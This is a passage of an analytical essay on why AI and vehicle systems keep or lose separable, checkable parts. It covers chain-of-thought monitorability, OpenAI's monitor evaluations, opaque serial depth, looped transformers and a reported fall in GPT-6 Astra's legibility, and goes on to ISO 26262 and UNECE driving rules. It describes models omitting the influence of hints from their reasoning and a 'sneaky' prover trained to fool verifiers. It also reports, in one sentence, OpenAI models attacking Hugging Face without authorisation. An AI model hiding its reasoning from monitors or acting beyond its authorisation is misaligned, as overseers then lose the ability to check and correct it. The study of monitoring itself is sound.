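Drexler expected a system that handles voice input to contain "interacting yet distinct speech recognition and semantic interpretation components". GPT-Live doesn't fit this, and Tesla's network doesn't fit his similar prediction about vision and planning. His doubts about training also look too strong now that one language model can translate, write code and hold a conversation. He did better on tools, since language models call search engines, databases and calculators instead of absorbing them, and developers can test each tool separately.

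Developers now train models to manage such parts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward used in training as

reward = r(performance) + λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish)

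The first term rewards good results, and the others reward working in parallel and finishing. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ change during training. No term rewards a division of labour that a person could easily follow. The later K2.6 can direct 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the resulting organisation as designed by AI, not by people.

The text that agents exchange can still be a real interface. If a sub-agent sees only the message it receives, deleting a sentence from that message removes the information, just as deleting a pedestrian from a classical object list does. But a person who spent one minute on each step would need 67 hours to check 4,000 steps. This supports Gwern's point about human approval and makes Drexler's separate parts less useful for oversight than they look on a diagram.

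Developers can also use records of a multi-agent system's work to train a single model that replaces it. *ParaAgent* (2026) did this with five specialised agents, including a planner, a retriever and an executor. The single model still has to produce a plan that declares which tools it will use and which calls depend on others. Software then checks that those tools are available and that the order of calls is possible.

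*W&D* (2026) gives a reason to merge sub-agents into one agent. A single agent that calls several tools at once can coordinate the calls in one line of reasoning, whereas sub-agents need more complicated management. Managing sub-agents is also a separate skill. On *SwarmBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 50 when directing teams on eight sets of tasks, with scores ranging from 10 to 88.

The use of routers, which choose a model for each request, has been less stable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it used a router to decide which requests needed deeper reasoning, as Fortune (2025) reported. After complaints, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In September it began testing another router that could send sensitive messages to a more careful model, and the company's Nick Turley, quoted by Willison (2025), said ChatGPT would disclose the active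 model when asked. By December OpenAI had removed the original router for free users and subscribers on the cheapest plan, who got the fastest and cheapest model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

A router's choice is easy to read and test, but this didn't prevent the router's removal. Gwern's argument implies that the main model would learn to decide for itself how long to think. Free users instead got a cheap default, which suggests that cost can lead a company to remove a module even when no better network has replaced it.

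### Many parts, one model

A company could build a medical research team from three copies of the same language model, instructed to act as planner, researcher and reviewer. An engineer could read every message and test each role separately. But if the model has learned a wrong drug dose, the researcher may report it and the reviewer, which shares the error, may approve it. Drexler recognized this danger and wrote that diversity among AI systems is essential for independent checks.

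Being able to replace parts is also less useful when the parts are copies of one model. If the company moves to a new model, the planner might improve while the reviewer gets worse. Running two different models would solve this, but would cost more to test and maintain. If the company insists on one model for everything, it must accept or reject all these changes together, as it would with a monolithic network, though it can still change the instructions and tools separately.

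*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) puts tools and sub-agents in a single pool and has a trained model call them in the same way. But a calculator is much easier to inspect than a sub-agent. An engineer can read the calculator's code and work out what it will do with any two numbers. The engineer can also read the sub-agent's reply, and its written reasoning may help if it reflects how the model reached the answer, but the network that produced both is still opaque. Counting the system's components therefore overstates how much of it people can check.

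### Why famous switches mislead

In speech recognition and translation, developers could easily measure the final result and had many examples to train on. Customers judged the transcript or the translation, while a readable pronunciation dictionary mattered mainly to engineers. In the terms of the robotaxi example, b was small, so even a modest t was enough to remove the readable parts. Driver assistance is closer to these cases than driverless operation is. The parts that survived had their own training data, could be replaced by the buyer, or controlled an action such as agreeing a price. This evidence suggests that a robotaxi's validation layer is more likely to survive than its object list.

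These cases probably make switching look more common than it is. Researchers write landmark papers when a single network beats a pipeline, but seldom when a company considers the alternatives and keeps its pipeline. Suppose 20 out of 100 products switch to a single network. If half of those become well known, but only one in 20 of the other 80 does, there will be ten well-known switches and four well-known pipelines. Someone who studied only the well-known cases would estimate the switching rate at 71 per cent instead of 20.

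The findings also depend on when a study ends. A study of speech recognition that ended in 2016 would have found that single networks performed poorly without a separate language model, and a study of voice assistants today would find them partway through the shift to single models. A fairer test would list every voice product on sale in one year and count how many still passed text between their parts five years later. The 12 systems in *EVA-Bench* included seven chains, three direct models and two hybrids, but researchers chose them for comparison, so the mix doesn't show what customers are buying.

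## Readable reasoning in frontier language models

A voice assistant built as a chain has a readable transcript because engineers put one between its parts. The most capable language models also write readable text partway through their work, although nobody designed it as an interface. Before answering a hard question, they write out their working, or chain of thought, which a person or another AI system can check for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended more research into this kind of monitoring, though they accepted that it misses some misbehaviour. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, which compete with each other, contributed to the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed substantially less than its predecessor's.

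### Why a chain of thought resembles an interface

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by passing numbers up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, the top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a calculation has more consecutive steps than the stack can perform in one pass. If a problem takes 50 steps of arithmetic, each depending on the last, and the model can do five per pass, it has to write at least nine intermediate results before the answer. Changing one of them changes the rest of the calculation, much as deleting a pedestrian from a classical driving system's object list changes the planned path.

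The hidden numbers behind earlier tokens also influence later tokens, so the answer depends on both the readable text, r, and the hidden numbers, z, as the planned path does in GM's software. But in a transformer, z can only move to higher layers as it passes from token to token, so it can carry only a limited number of consecutive steps.

A chain of thought also differs from an object list in having no fields that engineers require it to fill. It is readable because the model first learned to imitate human writing, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call a "natural language prior" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Later training rewards the model for solving hard problems, and so favours whatever text helps it do that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has shaped the text less than imitation has, but that much more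 of it could make it the stronger influence.

Engineers can test a perception module on its own by scoring it against labelled pedestrians, but they can't test a chain of thought this way because nobody has labels for the model's actual reasoning. The text also may not report what caused the answer. For example, a model that copied its answer from a hint in the question might write a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint.

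### The 2024 prover-verifier experiment

One way to get text that people can check is to train for it. Kirchner and colleagues did this in the experiment that gave the legibility tax its name, using three kinds of model:

- **A small verifier** learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- **A "helpful" prover** learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- **A "sneaky" prover** learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

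The training ran in rounds, so if the sneaky prover got a wrong solution past the verifier in one round, the verifier could learn from that mistake before the next. Over time the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training continued, which suggests that a small network can stand in for a human reader during training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same method can produce more convincing mistakes.

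The helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee's method of rewriting a finished solution may avoid most of that loss, but the solver can't have used the rewritten text to reach its answer.

OpenAI has taken nearly the opposite approach and avoids training chains of thought to look good. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. A penalty for suspicious reasoning could teach it to leave the suspicious parts out. When OpenAI released its early reasoning model o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to protect it from such pressure and partly to stop rivals from training on it. This policy requires little of OpenAI, but it also gives the company little control over how much the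 text reveals.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can work out properties of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's account of its study "Monitoring Monitorability", describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They get round the lack of labels by creating situations in which the researchers already know the right answer about the model:

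- **Intervention tests** change one thing, such as adding a hint to an exam question. If the model's answers change, the researchers know the hint mattered, and the monitor has to detect its influence.
- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to say which route the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

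The monitor is itself a language model. Its score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that it catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

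In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found a rise in the early steps and no meaningful decline overall. But two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. The models also scored very low on one test of whether their reasoning revealed a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

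Researchers gave monitors more information by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the model's answer. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases to avoid paying for longer reasoning every time.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI then trained a family of models of different sizes, with amounts of computing that varied a hundredfold, and gave them the same further training in mathematics, science and programming. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that solved the same share of test problems. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The extra computing needed to use the small model this way is called the monitorability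 tax.

The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. One unit is the cost of one token from the small model.

| Choice | Tokens written | Cost per token | Total cost | Problems solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 1,600 | 5 | 8,000 | 73% | 0.65 |

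The small model needs 60 per cent more units to get the same results, so the tax is 60 per cent. If the company uses 8,000 units with either model, the large model would solve another 3 per cent of the problems, and the tax is the performance lost by choosing the small one. OpenAI uses the term in both ways.

The comparison leaves out waiting time. If the large model writes 100 tokens a second and the small one 200, the user waits 10 seconds for the large model's brief reasoning and 40 seconds for the small model's longer reasoning. Customers may mind the delay more than the computing bill.

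OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well. The tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could differ on unfamiliar work. Even so, the result suggests that monitorability can decline through scaling alone. A larger model does more computing for each token, so it can do more of the work before it writes anything. OpenAI wrote that developers might have to accept the tax as models improved and took on higher-stakes work.

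### Recurrent depth

Developers can also give a model more computing per token by passing its hidden numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This is recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. The numbers go up through 22 blocks of layers, return to the bottom and go through the same 22 blocks again. Only then does the model produce a token. The number of block applications per token is

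22 blocks × 2 loops = 44

ByteDance's Ouro runs its 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block applications. A 2025 research model loops only the middle four of its eight blocks. At 64 loops, it performs 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 block applications.

Looping saves the memory needed to store separate blocks. It doesn't save computation compared with an ordinary 44-block model, because the numbers still go through 44 blocks. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it may need to write less because it can do more between tokens.

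### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much a model can do without writing, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest sequence of computing steps that doesn't pass through something readable. Parallel steps count as one. For example, a model can add four numbers in two steps by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the results. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

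By this method, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662 steps at its maximum text length. Doubling the length would add only 20. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts the steps slightly differently and gives a rough formula for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is the number of hidden values the model keeps for each token. Suppose a hypothetical model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

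| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The whole stack looped twice | 5,160 × 2 | 10,320 |
| The whole stack looped 32 times | 5,160 × 32 | 165,120 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden numbers, with no text | 5,160 × 1,000 | 5,160,000 |

A model that loops twice is therefore much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model that reasons without text. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has not increased much in recent years. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by letting them write more.

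Greater efficiency doesn't always add depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for an ordinary Gemma model with about as many active parameters. They used different text lengths for the two models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that mixture-of-experts designs, a popular way to cut costs, may also help monitoring.

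Opaque serial depth sets a limit on what a model can do between tokens, but it doesn't show what the model does. It also depends on what people agree to call readable. Redwood Research counts a chain of thought as readable even if further training has garbled it, so that companies can calculate depth before they train a model. The limit may also be too high to be useful. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who reports that specialists in circuit complexity think a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

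### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, described the commercial motive. Business customers were complaining about the cost of advanced models, and looping could get more performance from a model of a given size.

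Estimates of how much computing looping saves vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026 that kept computing per token, stored parameters and memory for earlier text roughly equal. In that comparison, looping cut the training computation needed for the same result by an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent. A developer that refused to loop would therefore need about 7 to 22 per cent more training computation, a range that includes the 10 per cent that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

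Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. This seems a weak reason to adopt looping, because OpenAI already hides most of the chain of thought from its customers. It can keep the text from rivals and still let its own monitors read it.

Pachocki responded to the reports in a post on X, saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that OpenAI said it had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

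### How much monitorability fell

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra's fall in monitorability among the most important safety facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the 2025 evaluations and a few newer ones. Astra's chains of thought were less informative than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Most of the gap came from Astra writing short or nearly empty chains that left out evidence a monitor needed.

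In two tests, the gap remained even between reasoning chains of similar length. In the test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains looked independent of that opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths |
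| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

OpenAI found that the higher score for actions reflected more openness in a few tests, but in others it came from quirks in the scoring or from Astra being worse at hiding what it had done.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra solved competition mathematics without writing any working. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem at which a model succeeds half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though still generally understandable. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

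OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. As the critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor* argues, the fall in monitorability weakens some of this evidence, because OpenAI also relies on chains of thought to judge how well its models behave.

### Did capability or architecture cause the fall?

OpenAI attributes the fall to capability. Tomek Korbak, who works there and was the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said the company believed it came from "a jump in intelligence", not from changes to the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on this kind of monitoring:

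- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it.
- Better initial training has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Raschka also doubts that looping was the cause. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs less backtracking, so it writes less. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody seems to consider Sol much less interpretable as a result. But OpenAI's 2025 study found that a large model that writes less is usually harder to monitor than a small one that writes more. Raschka's example supports the capability explanation, but it isn't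 a reason to worry less about monitoring.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't fully explain why the model is hard to monitor. From the earlier trend, its author would have expected Astra to manage five to nine minutes of mathematics without written working, but it managed 31. The essay also says OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their chains of thought, whereas Astra's control increased during training. Something other than a steady rise in capability seems to have changed, though the essay doesn't establish that it was the architecture.

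Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. It points out that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in ordinary models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon without written reasoning. Astra's horizon was 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings. If the relationship held, the increase in layers needed to explain the whole jump would be

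1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3

This estimate is rough, because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Still, it shows that a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4" doesn't rule out a large effect from architecture. In addition, Pachocki made the comparison with GPT-4, but monitorability fell relative to Sol, whose depth OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

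Another objection is that counting layers and loops may understate Astra's depth. A transformer stores hidden numbers from earlier tokens so that later ones can use them. If all the loops share one store, the first loop for a new token might read results from the last loop for the previous token. Depth could then build up from token to token without passing through text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested Astra, without written reasoning, on short programs in which each line changed a variable. Astra could follow programs about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove anything about the design. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared store and found it made their model worse, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to avoid one.

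OpenAI could settle much of this by training two versions of a smaller model, one looped and one not, with the same data and computing budget, and running its monitorability tests on both. If Astra can run with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could also test it at each setting.

### Will other companies follow?

Several critics worried less about Astra than about what it might encourage. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance there, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

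The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worried that the number of loops might be set low for now but easy to raise. The 2025 research model shows that this is possible. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, and whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64. On one test of everyday reasoning, its performance levelled off after about eight loops, but it continued to improve at mathematics and programming. A company with a model like this could respond to a competitor in days by raising the number of loops, without training a new model.

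So far, published models have not moved steadily towards more loops. The 2025 model had 3.5 billion parameters and averaged 32 loops in training. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 and the largest published looped model at the time of Astra's release, uses two. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved performance too little to justify the extra computation. If this holds for the largest models, the computation that loops require will limit how opaque they become, even without a rule or agreement.

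Other designs could add more depth. Redwood Research finds the depth of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning because the model's layers take more consecutive steps than standard ones. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma revises a whole passage repeatedly and carries hidden numbers between revisions, which gives it a high opaque serial depth by Redwood's definition. DeepMind's researchers say they can often work out what those numbers represent, but Redwood doubts such interpretation will fully replace readable reasoning in larger models. Outsiders can calculate depth only for models whose designs are public, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's main American rivals have made similar changes.

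### Competition, capability or neither?

Current evidence suggests that Astra's monitorability fell more because of capability than architecture. OpenAI's 2025 study had already linked larger models to less revealing chains of thought, and shorter chains account for most of the gap between Astra and Sol. Looping may have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

Competition could still be eroding readable reasoning without any company deciding to remove it. Customers who pay for computing prefer a model that solves a problem in fewer tokens, and each such improvement leaves less text to check. Tesla's driving modules disappeared only when the company replaced them, but a language model can keep its chain of thought while the text gradually loses information, as Bosch's interfaces might during joint training.

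OpenAI also has strong reasons to keep the text informative. In July 2026 several of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. In the robotaxi example's terms, b is large here. OpenAI has said it won't accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, though the system card doesn't specify the limit.

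OpenAI's approach so far resembles Waymo's, which kept a final check but merged the readable modules inside its driving model. When it released Astra, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves software tools, which it said required significant computing power. It did not accept the monitorability tax by offering a smaller model that thinks for longer in Astra's place. That choice is consistent with competitive pressure, but OpenAI might have made it even without rivals, because a more capable model is also more useful.

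Competition has therefore not been shown to erode readable reasoning, though growing capability has probably begun to. The evidence that competition erodes it would be stronger if a company increased its model's looping, or stopped paying for monitoring, soon after a rival had done so and gained customers.

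## Vehicle safety rules that assume separable components

In the robotaxi example, an approval rule kept readable parts in use even though each company would have saved money by dropping them. Carmakers already work under safety standards and approval rules written for machines made of separate parts, so we can check whether such rules have kept readable parts in driving software.

ISO 26262, the most detailed of these standards, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. It is voluntary, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it. China has its own version, which is cited in draft United Nations guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

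### How ISO 26262 passes a safety goal down to parts

Engineers start with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rate it on three scales:

- **Severity (S0 to S3)** is how serious the injuries would be.
- **Exposure (E0 to E4)** is how often the car is in situations where the failure would matter.
- **Controllability (C0 to C3)** is how hard it would be for the driver or anyone else to prevent the harm.

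Together these determine a hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. ASIL D requires the most rigorous development, while hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

Failing to brake could kill the pedestrian (S3), and a car in a city encounters pedestrians frequently (E4). Without a driver, nobody in the car can prevent the collision (C3), so the rating is ASIL D. If engineers assume a supervising driver could usually step in, controllability improves to C2 and the rating drops to ASIL C. At C1, it drops to ASIL B. The standard's requirements can therefore be less strict for driver assistance than for driverless operation, which fits the idea that testable parts matter less when a customer has to catch the software's mistakes. But the assumption about the driver may be generous. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at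 40 km/h, even a driver who brakes very hard has only about a second to notice the problem and react.

The engineers then write a safety goal, that the car must brake for pedestrians in its path, and divide it into requirements for each part (the figures are invented):

- **Perception** must report a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of her becoming visible.
- **Planning** must choose a path that stops short of her whenever the brakes can manage it.
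- **The braking system** must reach full pressure within 0.15 seconds.

All three requirements inherit ASIL D, because failing any one of them violates the safety goal. Different suppliers can now build and test the parts separately. This step depends on an architecture whose parts have defined functions.

### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows engineers to give the same requirement to two elements and lower the rating of one or both. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Engineers write the original rating in brackets, as in B(D), to show where the requirement came from.

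Suppose a car has its main driving software and a separate emergency braking system, both developed to B(D). Each must be able to stop the car for a pedestrian without help from the other. They must also be independent enough that no single event disables both and a failure in one doesn't spread to the other. Engineers still have to test the combination to ASIL D. The standard's target for random hardware faults, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, also applies to the pair as a whole.

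ASILs grade the care taken in development and aren't probabilities, but a little arithmetic shows how much harm even a rare shared cause can do. Let p be the chance that either system misses a pedestrian, and β the share of those misses that come from a cause common to both. Then

chance that both miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses have no shared causes, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100 million. If just 1 per cent of each system's misses have a cause shared with the other, both will miss the same pedestrian in about one case in a million, which is 100 times worse.

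A shared camera is the obvious common cause of failure, since low sun can blind the driving software and the emergency braking at once. Giving the emergency system its own radar would solve that problem, but the two systems may also share a power supply, a map or a set of training labels. If nobody labelled people pushing bicycles, two networks with different sensors could both learn to handle them badly.

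### Three designs under the standard

| Design | Where the ASIL D requirement goes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Modular stack | To every module in the chain | Perception is usually a neural network |
| Monolithic network | To the whole network | It has no smaller parts to take the requirement |
| Network with a validation layer | To the layer, with the network at QM(D) | The layer needs its own reliable view of the street |

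A modular stack suits the first half of the method, passing requirements down. It doesn't automatically qualify for the lower ratings, because perception and planning run in sequence and neither can do the other's job. To split the perception requirement, a company would need two perception systems, each able to detect the pedestrian without the other.

With a monolithic network, engineers can write requirements for the cameras, the computer and the brakes, but the network between them performs the whole driving task. ISO 26262's software methods also lose much of their value. For ASIL D, the standard strongly recommends tests that exercise every condition in the program's decisions. A network's program is mostly multiplication and addition, so one drive down an empty street could exercise nearly all of it. How the car treats pedestrians depends on the learned numbers, which those tests don't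 examine.

Adding a validation layer looks like the best option. If the layer meets D(D), developers can treat the network as QM(D) and retrain it as often as they like. But the layer must prevent the collision alone, so it has to detect the pedestrian. In practice, that probably requires a second neural network, which has the same problem on a smaller scale. A simple radar rule that brakes for any solid object would be easier to verify, but it would also brake for harmless objects. Uber had suppressed hard braking for one second in its Tempe test car because of false alarms like these. The layer also needs a safe alternative when it rejects a path, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is unsafe. A layer that takes some of its information from the driving model, as Waymo's seems to, would have trouble meeting the independence condition.

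### Hazards without a fault, and machine learning

ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, but a driving system can kill someone while every part works as designed, as Uber's did in Tempe.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard. Developers look for weaknesses in the design and for "triggering conditions" that expose them, such as glare or an unusual vehicle. They sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Analysis and redesign reduce the known hazards, while road tests and simulation are meant to uncover unknown ones. A company can apply this method to a monolithic network because much of the testing uses the whole car, but finding weaknesses by analysis is harder if engineers can't tell whether glare disrupted perception or planning.

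ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It requires engineers to specify, check and maintain training data, much as they would a software requirement. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from the surrounding system, then argue, with evidence, that the AI meets them.

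The developer still has to decide where the AI element begins and ends. For a pedestrian detector, a team can list the heights, clothing and lighting conditions that the data should cover, and count how many pedestrians the detector misses in each group. If the AI element is a monolithic driving network, the data has to cover all of driving, and people may disagree about the right action in a given scene. A developer can therefore argue under ISO/PAS 8800 that a monolithic network is safe, but the argument has to cover much more than it would for a pedestrian detector.

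### What makers of driver assistance must describe

ISO standards bind companies mainly through contracts. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker also needs type approval (official permission to sell a model) under regulations written by a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems that both steer and control speed, and its third annex lists what the manufacturer must document.

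The annex describes electronic control systems as "built from discrete functional components such as sensors, electronic control units and actuators". The manufacturer must supply:

- a list "collating all the units of the system", with the function of each unit and the signals that link them;
- a list of every input, with "a description of how each variable affects system behaviour";
- a list of the outputs that the system controls;
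- an explanation of the software's "outline architecture".

Most of the parts these duties describe are physical, although the wording seems to require a modular stack. "Units" are the smallest divisions the annex considers, and a computer running a monolithic network could be one unit. The required outputs are things the system controls, such as steering, so the documentation needn't include an object list that stays inside the computer. A company with a monolithic network could comply by providing a diagram that shows eight cameras, one computer and the brakes.

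The duty to explain how each input affects behaviour is harder to meet. A paragraph on each input may be enough if the inputs are "front camera" and "vehicle speed", but nobody could usefully describe how each pixel affects the steering. A strict authority could use this duty to ask for much more than a block diagram, though the annex does not specify how detailed the description must be.

Some of the regulation's driving requirements also depend on inspecting the design. UNECE uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for requirements that are hard to verify with performance tests and easier to verify by analysing the system's control strategies. For example, a system that starts a manoeuvre itself must be designed to follow national traffic rules. If the system uses hand-written rules, an assessor can read the line that makes the car stop at a stop sign, but for a network trained on human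 drivers, the manufacturer can offer only test results and its choice of training examples.

The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit and see how the car reacts. But the regulation forbids it from checking several simultaneous failures, and so leaves common causes of failure, the main threat to independence, to the manufacturer's own analysis. For declared capabilities, such as avoiding a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, a system has to pass only 90 per cent of the corresponding tests. That would be alarming for a driverless car, but the driver of a car with this system is supposed to be watching.

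But drivers are getting less to do. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes that let driver assistance systems overtake without the driver's confirmation and allow hands-off driving on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), a critical article by the European road safety group ETSC. Norway's representative warned that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If so, companies could offer nearly driverless products under rules that still rely on a driver to catch mistakes.

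### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the same UN forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places with type approval, such as the EU and Japan, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national rules. Both cover Level 4, as well as Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but a person must take over when asked.

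Regulation No. 185 isn't law yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules should take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules have four main elements:

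- **Safety management system.** The authority audits how the company finds and controls risks, from design until the cars leave service.
- **Safety case.** The company sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Testing.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the company must show that its simulator is credible.
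- **In-service monitoring.** The company tracks how its cars perform after approval and reports serious events. The cars must also store safety data.

In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The assessor still runs some confirmatory tests, and draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets the assessor choose them after reading the system description and the safety claims. For example, if the company claims its car handles pedestrians at night, the assessor can test that.

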